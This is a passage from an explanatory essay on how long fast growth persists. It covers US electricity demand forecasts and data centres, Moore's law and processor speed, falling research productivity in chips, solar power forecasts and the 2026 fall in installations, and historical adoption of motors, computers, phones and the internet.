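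Forecasts stayed too high long after the 1980s. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) compared forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid operators that cover about three-quarters of the US supply. Between 2009 and 2023, the forecasts were typically higher than actual generation, even though they predicted little growth.

### Flat years and the return of growth

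For two decades after the oil shocks, electricity use grew almost exactly as fast as the economy. It began to grow more slowly than the economy in the mid-1990s, according to Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*. Faruqui and Shultz put average growth at 0.85% a year in the first decade of this century. Total use was nearly flat from about 2005. EIA's *Use of electricity* reports that use fell in only 12 years between 1950 and 2025, nine of them after 2007.

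The recession that began in December 2007 can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed weak after it ended. Faruqui and Shultz report that forecasters overestimated demand even when their models used actual economic growth. Besides the weak economy, they blame efficiency programmes, stricter standards, customers generating their own power and a switch from electricity to cheap natural gas. The last two were mostly expectations at the time. In the forecast they cite, for example, customers who sold surplus power back to the grid would account for only 0.1% of sales by 2030.

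In 2013 EIA expected no sharp rebound unless some new electricity-using device spread very rapidly, and suggested that electric vehicles might be one. Growth returned, at 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, and data centres were a large part of the reason. In January 2026, EIA (2026) forecast 1% growth for that year and named large computing centres as the main cause of what it expected to be the strongest four years of growth since 2000. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that by October EIA had raised its 2026 forecast to 2.2% and expected 1.6% in 2027.

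Data centres' part in the increase is harder to determine. According to Utility Dive, EIA attributes 63% of the 2026 increase in electricity sales to commercial customers, but that category also includes shops and offices. Koomey and colleagues, whose report was funded by the chipmaker Nvidia, put data centres at about 2% of US electricity use in 2020. In the highest forecast they cite, the share reaches about 8% in 2030, which would require data centres' electricity use to grow by more than 15% a year for a decade. Even growth that fast has a limited effect on the national total while the share is small. If data centres use 5% of the country's electricity, growing by 15% in a year adds 0.75 percentage points to national growth.

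Electricity use by data centres in the United States roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, but it barely grew from 2010 to 2018, after operators turned to efficiency. Forecasts based on planned projects can count the same data centre more than once, because developers often approach several utilities before choosing a site.

Demand is growing much faster in some places than in others. In 2023 the utility Georgia Power forecast a 75% increase in generation by 2033, or 5.8% a year, while the 14 utilities and grid operators together expected 2.4%. The industry now risks having too little capacity as well as too much. In July 2026 PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, held an auction to secure future capacity and fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, according to EconoTimes (2026).

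None of the national forecasts comes near the old growth rates. The consultancy McKinsey projects growth of 3.5% a year until 2040. Ritchie finds that this would require 150 to 250 TWh of new generation every year, more than the country has ever added for long. At ten percent, the United States would have to add about 420 TWh in the first year, well above its entire electricity use in 1950.

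## Computer chips: fast growth that stopped for one measure and not another

The number of transistors in a leading processor has grown by about 40% a year since 1971. The speed at which a processor runs a single program grew by about 50% a year until 2003, after which growth slowed in steps to a few percent a year. People have called both trends Moore's law.

### Moore's forecast and the transistor count

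A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, looked for the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Adding components divides the cost of a chip among more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to be defective, so the cost per component falls at first and then rises. In 1965 it was lowest at 50 components per chip.

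That number had roughly doubled every year. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, which would take the cheapest chip to 65,000 components by 1975. He had extrapolated from five data points for 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

The forecast held, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth into its causes. Between 1959 and 1975 the most complex chips had gone from one component to about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for a factor of 32, and better design, which left less of the surface unused, for the remaining factor of about 100. By 1975 little unused space remained, and Moore thought better design could add at most another factor of four. He expected the doubling time to lengthen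 from one year to two by the end of the decade, which would cut annual growth from 100% to 41%. His figures support this, since larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the count every 1.7 years.

The slowdown came sooner than Moore expected. He had counted on a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to keep up the old pace for a few more years. But natural background radiation disturbed these chips, and they failed as computer memory (Mollick 2006, *Establishing Moore's Law*). By the late 1970s the doubling time was about two years.

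It has stayed close to that, at least for the largest products. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors (González, 2018, *Trends in Processor Architecture*). Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor, has 336 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*). NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that systems built on Rubin were moving into full production. The transistor count therefore rose 146-million-fold in 55 years, or 41% a year.

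The close match depends partly on what counts as one chip. Rubin consists of two connected pieces of silicon, each about 800 square millimetres, which HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) describes as the largest size factories can make. Counting only one piece lowers the growth rate slightly, to 39% a year. Some of the remaining growth in the transistor count also came from larger pieces of silicon rather than smaller transistors.

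Density, the number of transistors in a given area, is a stricter test. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) compares Intel's processors with Moore's two-year doubling. The processors began to fall behind around 2000, and by 2018 the gap was about 15-fold. If the whole gap opened in those 18 years, density grew by an average of about 22% a year. The latest generation of AI processors also fell short of Moore's rate. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that Rubin has 62% more transistors than the previous generation, Blackwell, which is 27% a year if a generation lasts two years.

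### The speed of a single program

Doubling the transistors in a processor less than doubles its speed. González cites Fred Pollack's rule of thumb that performance rises roughly with the square root of a processor's area. Doubling the area, or the number of transistors in the same area, would then add about 40% to performance.

*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), a textbook chapter by Turing Award winners John Hennessy and David Patterson, compares how fast processors run a standard set of programs, with a 1970s computer, the VAX-11/780, as the baseline. The clock rate in the third column is the number of steps, or cycles, that a processor takes per second.

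| Period | Growth in program speed per year | Growth in clock rate per year | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | under 15% | Better transistors |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | almost 40% | Simpler instructions, several in progress at once |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | under 2% | Limits on power and on overlapping instructions |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | under 2% | Limits on splitting work between cores |
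| From 2015 | 3.5% | under 2% | Slower progress in transistors |

At 52% a year, speed doubled every 20 months and rose roughly a thousandfold over 17 years. At 3.5%, doubling takes 20 years. Growth was near ten percent a year only briefly, in the early 2010s, as it slowed.

The later rates are less certain than the earlier ones. The standard programs changed several times, so Hennessy and Patterson rescaled the results to join them into one series. Since 2007 the fastest results have also come from software that automatically spreads a program over several processor cores, so the speed of a single core has probably grown more slowly than the table suggests.

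The final 3.5% figure is based on only a few years of data and may not reflect later growth. A 2020 comparison of test scores on the blog Nintil found that Intel's chips had become 1.5 times as fast since 2016 on single-threaded work, which uses one core, or about 11% faster a year. AMD's had become six times as fast, but AMD had started far behind. A comparison of a few chips is weaker evidence than a 40-year series, but it suggests that growth had not stopped altogether.

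The jump in 1986 came from a change in design. The time a program takes is the product of three numbers:

time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

Designers in the 1970s had competed by adding complicated instructions. In the early 1980s, Hennessy, Patterson and others built processors with a small set of simple instructions, an approach called RISC (reduced instruction set computer). Engineers at the Digital Equipment Corporation later found that a processor with complicated instructions needed about 75% as many instructions as a RISC processor to run the same program, but took five or six times as many cycles for each. The RISC processor was therefore about four times as fast.

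Simple instructions were also easier to overlap. A modern processor works like an assembly line, starting new instructions before it has finished the old ones. Designers split the work into more stages, so each stage took less time and the clock could run faster. The faster clock accounted for most of the 52%, and getting more done in each cycle added about 9% a year.

Overlapping has a limit, because about a quarter of instructions are branches, points where the next step depends on a result that the processor doesn't have yet. The processor has to guess, and if the guess is wrong, it throws away everything it started afterwards. Hennessy and Patterson give the example of a processor with 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches. To keep wasted work down to 10%, it must guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, since 0.993 to the 15th power is 0.90. Few programs are that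 predictable. One Intel processor wasted an average of 19% of its instructions.

### Why smaller transistors stopped bringing faster clocks

Until the early 2000s, designers could raise the clock rate with each generation because smaller transistors switch faster and use less energy. Moore noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out the exact proportions, which engineers now call Dennard scaling.

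The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains the reasoning. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt) and to the square of the voltage. The heat from a square millimetre of chip therefore depends on four things:

power per area ∝ transistors per area × capacitance × voltage² × switching rate

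Suppose a new generation of chips makes every dimension 30% smaller and lowers the voltage by 30%. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, and each can switch 43% faster. Capacitance per transistor falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the square of the voltage falls to 0.49. The chip's power use changes by the product of these factors, 2 × 1.43 × 0.7 × 0.49, which is about 1, so the chip runs no hotter.

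The voltage fell more slowly than that. A transistor that works at a very low voltage never switches off completely, so it leaks current even when idle. González finds that the minimum voltage fell by only about 15% per generation. Putting 0.85² into the formula in place of 0.49 gives about 1.45, or 45% more heat from the same area in each generation. Over five generations, or about ten years, that compounds to a more than sixfold increase.

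Faster transistors alone would have raised clock rates by 43% per two-year generation, or about 20% a year, but the longer assembly lines brought the increase to almost 40% a year. The National Research Council considers this extra increase the main source of the power problem. By the early 1990s, processors gave off more heat per unit of area than the coil of a kitchen hot plate, and the figure kept rising for another ten years. Air cooling can remove at most about 130 watts from a chip, and once processors reached that limit, their makers could no longer raise clock rates.

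Sources give different dates for the end of Dennard scaling. The textbook puts the effect on program speed in 2003, while Hennessy and Patterson's article says the scaling itself slowed significantly in 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. These dates are compatible because even a small shortfall in scaling could hurt the speed of processors that already ran close to the cooling limit, years before the scaling ended.

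### Why more cores help only some work

Each generation of chips still had more transistors, and manufacturers used them to add cores. A core is a complete processor, so a chip with four cores can do four things at once. For a company that runs thousands of unrelated tasks, four cores at the same speed are nearly as good as one core four times as fast. For someone waiting for a single program to finish, the extra cores help only if the program can be split among them.

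Gene Amdahl described the limit in 1967. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and the rest can be divided evenly among n cores, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a program needs 100 minutes on one core and 10 of those minutes can't be split among cores, four cores finish it in 32.5 minutes, because the other 90 minutes of work shrink to 22.5. Sixteen cores take 15.6 minutes. Quadrupling the hardware to 64 cores saves only about four more minutes, bringing the time to 11.4. Even with unlimited cores, the program would take 10 minutes, so it can never run more than ten times as fast as on one core.

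Real programs usually do worse than this because their parts have to exchange data and wait for each other. The extra cores also use power even when they contribute little. The chip must stay within its cooling limit, so designers often slow some cores down or switch them off, a practice nicknamed "dark silicon".

Much of the arithmetic in AI models consists of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a chip can compute many entries of the result at the same time. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which the company began using in 2015 to run its AI models, was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor on a mix of six such tasks, according to Hennessy and Patterson. It achieved this by leaving out much of what general-purpose processors need, such as branch prediction, and by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. A company gets this kind of gain only once, when it switches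 to specialised chips, and only for programs those chips can run.

### What steady growth cost

Even where growth in transistors did continue, it took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers would produce the same percentage growth every year, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. For chips, Bloom and colleagues take as given that the number of transistors has doubled every two years since 1971, and ask how the number of researchers changed.

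For each year, they added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired. This method includes spending on laboratories and gives less weight to less skilled staff, who earn less.

By this measure, research effort in 2014 was 18 times what it had been in 1971. The growth rate had not changed, so research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. It fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Companies had to expand their research by about 7% a year to keep the growth rate constant.

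The size of the fall in productivity depends on which research spending is counted. It is 8-fold if each company's budget is counted in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. Counting only Intel and AMD gives 352-fold, but that figure mostly reflects the growth of two small companies into large ones. In 1971 Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research. Any early research missing from the total would make the increase in research, and so the fall in productivity, look too large. But if the growth in transistors slowed in later years, as Intel's density figures suggest, productivity fell by more than 18-fold.

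Nintil repeated the calculation for one large manufacturer, TSMC, and the equipment makers, leaving out companies that mainly design chips. It found that research effort rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 11% a year. Bloom and colleagues also estimated an 8-fold rise, but over 43 years, which is 5% a year. Nintil nevertheless treats the two estimates as agreeing. Some of the difference may come from TSMC's growth from a small company, as it took over work that other firms had previously done for themselves.

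The economist Brad DeLong objects to this measure. In *Must-Read* (2017), a response to an early draft that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, he points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling had to add 32 million times as much density as the first. He argues that needing only 25 times as many researchers to do this hardly shows that ideas have become harder to find. He also argues that exponential growth isn't the natural thing to expect just because exponential models are easy to write down.

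He is clearly right if productivity is measured in transistors. Density that doubles every two years rises about 3 million-fold in 43 years. With 18 times as many researchers, each one in 2014 was adding roughly 165,000 times as much density per year as one in 1971, even though productivity in percentage terms fell 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording. For convenience, they define an idea as a proportional improvement, and they write that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

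But DeLong's objection doesn't undermine their result for anyone forecasting that something will grow by a fixed percentage every year. Such a forecast already uses the measure he questions, and by that measure the research bill rose 18-fold. If he is right that constant percentage growth isn't natural, the forecast needs more support, because somebody has to keep paying for the increase in research. With a fixed number of researchers and research productivity still falling at 6.8% a year, the growth rate of chips would have halved in about ten years. The halving would have taken somewhat longer if productivity falls because of past progress, since slower progress would then also slow the fall. The same reasoning applies to research on AI, where effort has also been growing.

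### One name, several measures

Mollick shows that Moore's law has been a series of different forecasts since 1965. The first was about the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. By 1975 Moore was writing about the most complex chips available, and by the early 1980s people in the industry applied the law to memory chips, which had become the densest product. Popular versions were about performance instead of transistors, with a doubling every 18 months, or growth of 59% a year. Each new version fitted the industry of its time, so the law seemed accurate even when an earlier version would have failed.

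Moore's original version is now faltering. Patterson (2023) says in a lecture that manufacturers can still double the number of transistors, but no longer at the same cost or power. To build larger processors, they now connect several smaller pieces of silicon in one package. This saves money because small pieces are less likely to contain a defect, and it makes room for more cores, but the cores are no faster. The number of transistors per package can therefore keep rising after transistors have stopped getting cheaper.

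The most publicized measure has changed again with AI processors. SiliconANGLE reports that Rubin can perform up to 50 quadrillion operations per second on a compact number format, five times as many as Blackwell, with only 62% more transistors. For companies that run AI models, operations per second may well be a more useful measure than transistor count, and computing power per dollar is more useful still. But operations per second is a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a program whose steps must be done one after another. If the 52% annual trend had continued after 2003, such a program would have run about 150 times as fast by 2015, but it ran only about eight times as fast.

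## Solar power: two decades of growth that forecasters underrated

For about two decades, forecasters expected solar power's growth to fade early, but it stayed well above ten percent a year. Planners in the 1970s made the opposite mistake when they kept expecting fast growth in US electricity use long after it had slowed.

Solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025, 30% more than the year before, according to the think tank Ember. In PV Tech's *Record-breaking solar generation in 2025 points to ‘structural changes’* (2026), Ember's analyst Nicolas Fulghum calls this the highest growth rate in eight years and says that solar generation doubles about every three years and has grown tenfold in ten. The two figures are consistent, since tenfold growth in a decade is 26% a year, which means doubling every three years. Growth was even faster when the industry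 was small. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) put it at an average of 44% a year over the previous 30 years, a doubling every 23 months.

### Forecasts that levelled off too early

The best-known forecasts came from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In 2000 the IEA predicted that the world would have 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2020, according to an Energy Bulletin article. One gigawatt is the output of a large power plant, although solar panels reach full capacity only in strong sunlight. Based on the growth reported in SolarPower Europe's *New report* (2026), the world had about 1,000 GW by early 2022, more than 50 times the IEA's prediction for 2020.

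Later forecasts were also too low. Business Insider describes one in which the world would add 50 GW a year and growth would level out in 2017. In 2023 the world added about 452 GW, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). More recently, the IEA expected additions to average around 540 GW a year through 2035, TaiyangNews reports. The world already added more than that in 2025, with 605 GW by the agency's own count, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

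Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the error recurred. In each new outlook, the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest annual installations, then assumed that they would stay at about that level. Its forecasts of total capacity therefore rose in a straight line, as in exponential growth bias.

The IEA scenario that Koomey discusses covers policies that governments had adopted or announced, and solar power long depended on subsidies that might not last. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the whole error, because even the IEA's most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar, according to a review of the outlooks since 1993 described in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

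Short-range forecasts were closer but still tended to be low. Each first quarter, the research company BloombergNEF forecasts solar installations for the current year, and since 2011 its forecasts have averaged about 10% below what developers installed, according to pv magazine. The IEA sometimes missed by more. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency expected the Covid-19 pandemic to hit renewable energy badly, then a year later raised its forecast for wind and solar growth in 2021 by nearly 40%.

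### How falling costs and rising production fed each other

Way and colleagues find that the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell by close to ten percent a year for several decades. In their longest comparison for solar, the cost has fallen more than a thousandfold since its first commercial use in 1958. A thousandfold fall over the 62 years to 2020 is 10.5% a year.

The decline was faster in the 2010s, at 15% a year. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency that imply an average decline of 13% a year from 2010 to 2025. If the two series are comparable, costs have fallen by a little over 9% a year since 2020.

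Cheaper panels pay for themselves in more places, so developers order more of them. Manufacturers then build larger factories, improve their methods and spend more on research, which lowers the cost again. This pattern fits Wright's law, which ties cost to total production. Way and colleagues caution that costs fall because of things that rise together with production, such as research and effort, and that production is easier to measure. Output grew by an average of 44% a year while cost fell by ten percent a year, so each doubling of output came with a cost reduction of about 18%.

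Governments kept this process going while solar was expensive, for example by guaranteeing developers a fixed price for their electricity. Fulghum argues that low costs are now reason enough to build solar even where it has little political support, and gives Texas's liberalized electricity market as an example.

Forecasters underestimated the fall in costs as badly as the growth in capacity. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine climate-economics modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, so a system that cost $100 in 2010 cost $20 in 2020, rather than the $77 the average projection implied.

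Many of these models included Wright's law, but their builders also limited how fast solar could spread and set a minimum below which its cost could not fall. They added limits because the models calculate the cheapest way to supply energy, often with perfect foresight, and would otherwise build solar implausibly fast. But the real cost repeatedly fell below the minimum. A forecast made in 2010 using Wright's law alone came far closer to the actual cost in 2020.

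### Why the total kept growing as installations slowed

Growth in yearly installations has slowed sharply since 2023, while growth in generation has increased. The table combines RenewEconomy's installation figures with Ember's generation figures.

| Year | Capacity installed (GW) | Growth in installations | Generation added (TWh) | Growth in generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 452 | 85% | 331 | 25% |
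| 2024 | 595 | 32% | 479 | 29% |
| 2025 | 664 | 12% | 636 | 30% |

Annual solar installations and total capacity can grow at different rates. Total capacity was roughly 2,300 GW at the start of 2025, and adding 664 GW that year increased it by 28%, even though annual installations had grown by only 12%. The same distinction applies to yearly sales of AI chips and the total in use.

When annual installations grow more slowly than total capacity, as they did in 2025, the growth rate of total capacity starts to fall. Generation growth slows later, because a panel that starts up in July produces for only half of its first year, so many of the panels installed in 2025 will also add to generation in 2026. TaiyangNews reports that the IEA expects solar to add around 600 TWh in 2026, which would be growth of a little over a fifth in a year when installations fall.

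Suppose the world has 3,000 GW of solar capacity at the start of 2026, installs 600 GW every year and scraps no panels. Total capacity then grows by 20% in 2026, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2031. By the end of 2031 it is 2.2 times its starting size, having grown by an average of 14% a year. So total capacity can grow faster than ten percent a year for five years after annual installations stop growing. The example is close to the IEA's current forecast of 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031, which Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*.

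If Wright's law holds, costs would also fall more slowly once annual installations level off. In the example, total capacity takes five years to double and then another ten to double again. If each doubling cuts costs by 18%, they would fall by about 4% a year over the first five years and 2% a year over the next ten, compared with 10% a year in the past.

### The fall in 2026

In June 2026 the industry association SolarPower Europe forecast that installations would fall by 8% that year, the first fall in more than 20 years. Newer forecasts are lower. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) gives the November figures from the IEA and BloombergNEF, and *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (Joule Post, 2026) gives BloombergNEF's figure for 2025.

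| Forecaster | Installed in 2025 (GW) | Forecast for 2026 (GW) | Change | Forecast for 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarPower Europe, June | 664 | 612 | −8% | 864 |
| IEA, November | 634 | 547 | −14% | 632 |
| BloombergNEF, November | 655 | 556 | −15% | 658 |

The figures for 2025 differ partly because some sources count the direct current that panels can produce, while others count the smaller amount of alternating current that reaches the grid. China installed close to 370 GW by the first method and about 315 GW by the second, according to TaiyangNews. Analysts also disagree about how unusual the fall is. The research firm GlobalData, in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), calls it the first since 2018.

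This time BloombergNEF was too optimistic. It kept its December 2025 forecast of 649 GW for 2026 until August, then cut it to 584 GW in October and 556 GW at the end of November. According to Joule Post, its analysts called the situation "uncharted territory", after nearly two decades in which most analysts had underestimated solar.

The main cause is a policy change in China, which accounted for 58% of installations in 2025. In June of that year, the government stopped guaranteeing fixed payments for new solar and wind projects and moved them to competitive auctions. Developers hurried to finish projects before the change and then cut back, according to *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (Energy Connects, 2025). *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that installations in China fell by almost 55% in the first nine months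 of 2026. The rush had raised the 2025 figure, which makes the fall look steeper. For the whole year, BloombergNEF expects a fall of 37%, from 383 GW to 243 GW.

BloombergNEF's figures imply that installations outside China will rise 15%, from 272 GW to 313 GW. If the Chinese policy were the only problem, the slowdown might end once developers in China had adjusted.

The other cause, saturation, is likely to last longer. Solar panels in the same region all produce most of their electricity around midday. When there are enough of them, the midday price drops to zero or below, and grid operators tell some plants to switch off (curtailment). In the first quarter of 2026, Spain had 397 hours of negative prices, more than a third of its daytime hours, according to pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026). Saturation also makes China's new policy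 more damaging, because developers there now depend on market prices, which have collapsed at midday in provinces with a lot of solar. Cheaper panels don't solve this, because even a cheap panel can't pay for itself if its electricity sells for nothing.

Batteries can help by storing midday electricity for the evening. Fulghum estimates that the batteries installed in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar generation to other hours. In Chile and Australia the figure was over 50%, enough to add solar without increasing the midday peak. The price of battery packs for grid storage also fell by 45% in 2025. But the batteries that BloombergNEF expected the world to add in 2026 would hold only about 43 minutes of peak output from that year's new panels.

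All three forecasters expect installations to grow again after 2026, but the IEA and BloombergNEF expect them to be at only about the 2025 level in 2030. BloombergNEF has cut its 2030 forecast by more than 200 GW since mid-2025. SolarPower Europe's higher forecast would mean average growth of 5.4% a year from 2025, but it predates the autumn cuts and comes from an industry association.

The IEA has often been wrong in forecasting level installations, so a new forecast of this kind deserves some suspicion. But the evidence is better now, because installations have actually fallen, whereas they were still rising when the earlier forecasts were made. Saturation also gets worse as total capacity grows. Installations could well set new records later, but a return to the growth rates of 2023 and 2024 looks unlikely.

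Growth in generation will have to slow too. Solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, and total demand has grown by an average of 2.7% a year over the past decade, according to *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026). If demand keeps growing at that rate, solar would supply all of the world's electricity in about ten years if it grew at 30% a year, and in about 35 years at 10%. In BloombergNEF's economic model, solar supplies just over 30% of electricity in 2050, which implies growth of about 8% a year. Its lead solar analyst, Jenny Chase, expects the real figure to be higher, because solar and storage have usually beaten forecasts.

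## How earlier inventions spread through homes and firms

In the American records below, the share of homes or factories using a new technology grew by at least ten percent a year for between six and about 25 years. These periods were limited partly because a share can't exceed 100%, so faster growth has to end sooner. A share that starts at 1% reaches 100% in about 48 years if it grows by ten percent a year, and in less than 18 years if it grows by 30% a year.

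### Four adoption records

The table shows how fast each share grew, in percent and in percentage points per year. For electric motors, the share is their part of the total power capacity factories used to drive machines, calculated from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. For the other three, it is the share of US households that owned the product or had the service, from Woo and Magee's *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017).

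| Technology | Early stretch | Middle stretch | Late stretch | Years at ten percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1889–1909 (0.3% to 25%): 25%, 1.2 points | 1909–1919 (25% to 53%): 8%, 2.8 points | 1919–1939 (53% to 86%): 2.4%, 1.7 points | 20 |
| Personal computer | 1975–1986 (0 to 10%): 0.9 points | 1986–1996 (10% to 30%): 12%, 2 points | 1996–2000 (30% to 50%): 14%, 5 points | 14 to 25 |
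| Mobile phone | 1983–1994 (0 to 10%): 0.9 points | 1994–1998 (10% to 30%): 32%, 5 points | 1998–2001 (30% to 50%): 19%, 6.7 points | 7 to 18 |
| Internet | 1989–1995 (0 to 10%): 1.7 points | 1995–1999 (10% to 30%): 32%, 5 points | 1999–2001 (30% to 50%): 29%, 10 points | 6 to 12 |

The early stretches of the household products have no percentage because percentage growth from zero is undefined. In the last column, the lower figure leaves those years out and the higher one includes them. All the rates are averages over a stretch, so single years may have been above or below ten percent. The household dates are approximate because Woo and Magee give the year each product came on the market and its average speed between milestones. If the internet took three years instead of two to go from 30% to 50%, it grew 19% a year, not 29%.

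The household records stop at 50% adoption. Growth of ten percent a year could have continued for at most seven more years before every household had the product.

Electric motors came closest to a textbook S-curve, on which percentage growth falls from the start. Their share of factory power grew by 33% a year in the 1890s and 18% a year in the following decade. Atack and Bateman's figures in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, which are on a slightly different basis, imply growth of 17% a year from 1904 to 1909 and 9% from 1909 to 1914. Growth therefore dropped below ten percent a year when the share was only about a quarter, although the share gained the most percentage points in a later decade.

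The motors' total horsepower kept growing by more than ten percent a year for another decade, until 1919, because factories were adding machinery of all kinds. A forecast of ten percent annual growth would have held for about 20 years for the motors' share and about 30 years for their total horsepower.

The personal computer was an exception, because its percentage growth rose slightly as it spread, from 12% to 14% a year. It took ten years to go from 10% to 30% of households, then four more to reach 50%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the second step would have taken six years. One likely reason for the faster growth is that the internet arrived in the middle of this period and gave people something new to do with a computer. The internet in turn could spread quickly because many homes already had a computer and a telephone line.

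Adoption can also fall. During the Great Depression, the share of American homes with a telephone dropped as many families gave theirs up to save money. Families could save this way because a telephone required a monthly payment, unlike a refrigerator they had already bought.

### Do technologies that improve faster also spread faster?

The computer, the mobile phone and the internet all relied on technologies that were improving very quickly. Woo and Magee tested whether the pace of improvement affected how quickly products spread, using 18 products that came on the US market between 1898 and 1997. Fifteen were for households, from the car to the DVD player. The others were the tractor, for farms, and two kinds of medical scanner, for hospitals.

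They matched each product with the main technology behind it and that technology's yearly rate of improvement. For the computer, the measure was the number of transistors on a processor, which grew by about 36% a year. For the washing machine, it was the power of an electric motor per kilogram, which grew by about 3% a year. They then compared these rates with the speed of adoption in three stages: up to 10%, 10% to 30%, and 30% to 50%.

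Products based on faster-improving technologies spread faster, mostly at the beginning. After allowing for price and type of buyer, products whose technology improved ten percentage points faster reached the first 10% of the market 24% faster. In the next stage the difference was 19%, with weaker statistical support, and in the last stage it was small enough to be chance. Price mattered more than the rate of improvement. Household products that cost over about $1,000 in 2015 dollars took more than twice as long as cheaper ones to reach the first 10% of the market.

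The same data give a rough base rate for adoption. Thirteen of the 18 products grew by an average of at least ten percent a year as they went from 10% to 50% of the market. The median product took 11 years, which is 16% a year. The five slower ones were the washing machine, dishwasher, clothes dryer, home air conditioner and tractor. All five used motors or engines that improved by about 3% a year. But the refrigerator used the same kind of motor and went from 10% to 50% of households in 11 years, so slow technical progress didn't rule out fast adoption.

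This base rate is too optimistic for a product that has only just appeared, because Woo and Magee included only products that eventually passed 50%. The test also has fewer than 18 independent cases, because its 18 products share 11 technologies, with five appliances all assigned the same motor. Woo and Magee also didn't control for the date. The older products mostly used slowly improving technologies, so if households adopted everything faster in the 1990s than in the 1920s, for instance because they were richer, that would produce some of the same pattern.

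They also asked why adoption slows near the end, and concluded that the market fills up while the technology keeps improving. The underlying technology improved more slowly in the later period for ten of the 18 products and faster for the other eight, which is about what chance would produce. However, their later period includes the earlier one (for the car, they compared 1896–1915 with 1896–1925), which makes a real slowdown harder to detect. Saturation is still the simplest explanation for products that nearly everyone ended up owning.

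### Factories that had to be rebuilt

A household can plug in a refrigerator and benefit the same day, but factories that bought electric motors often gained little for decades. The economic historian Paul David is known for explaining this delay. His explanation depends on how factories used power before electricity, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes in detail.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shaft. The shaft and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire floor.

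The first factories to electrify replaced only the engine and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the next arrangement, group drive, each department had its own motor and a shorter shaft, so it could run while the others stood idle. The last step was unit drive, which put a separate motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

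Energy savings were never a strong reason to switch. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. Unit drive was also expensive to install. A motor that drives a group of machines can be sized for their average load, because they rarely all need full power at once, but a separate motor has to meet its own machine's maximum. Separate motors therefore often needed five to seven times as much total capacity.

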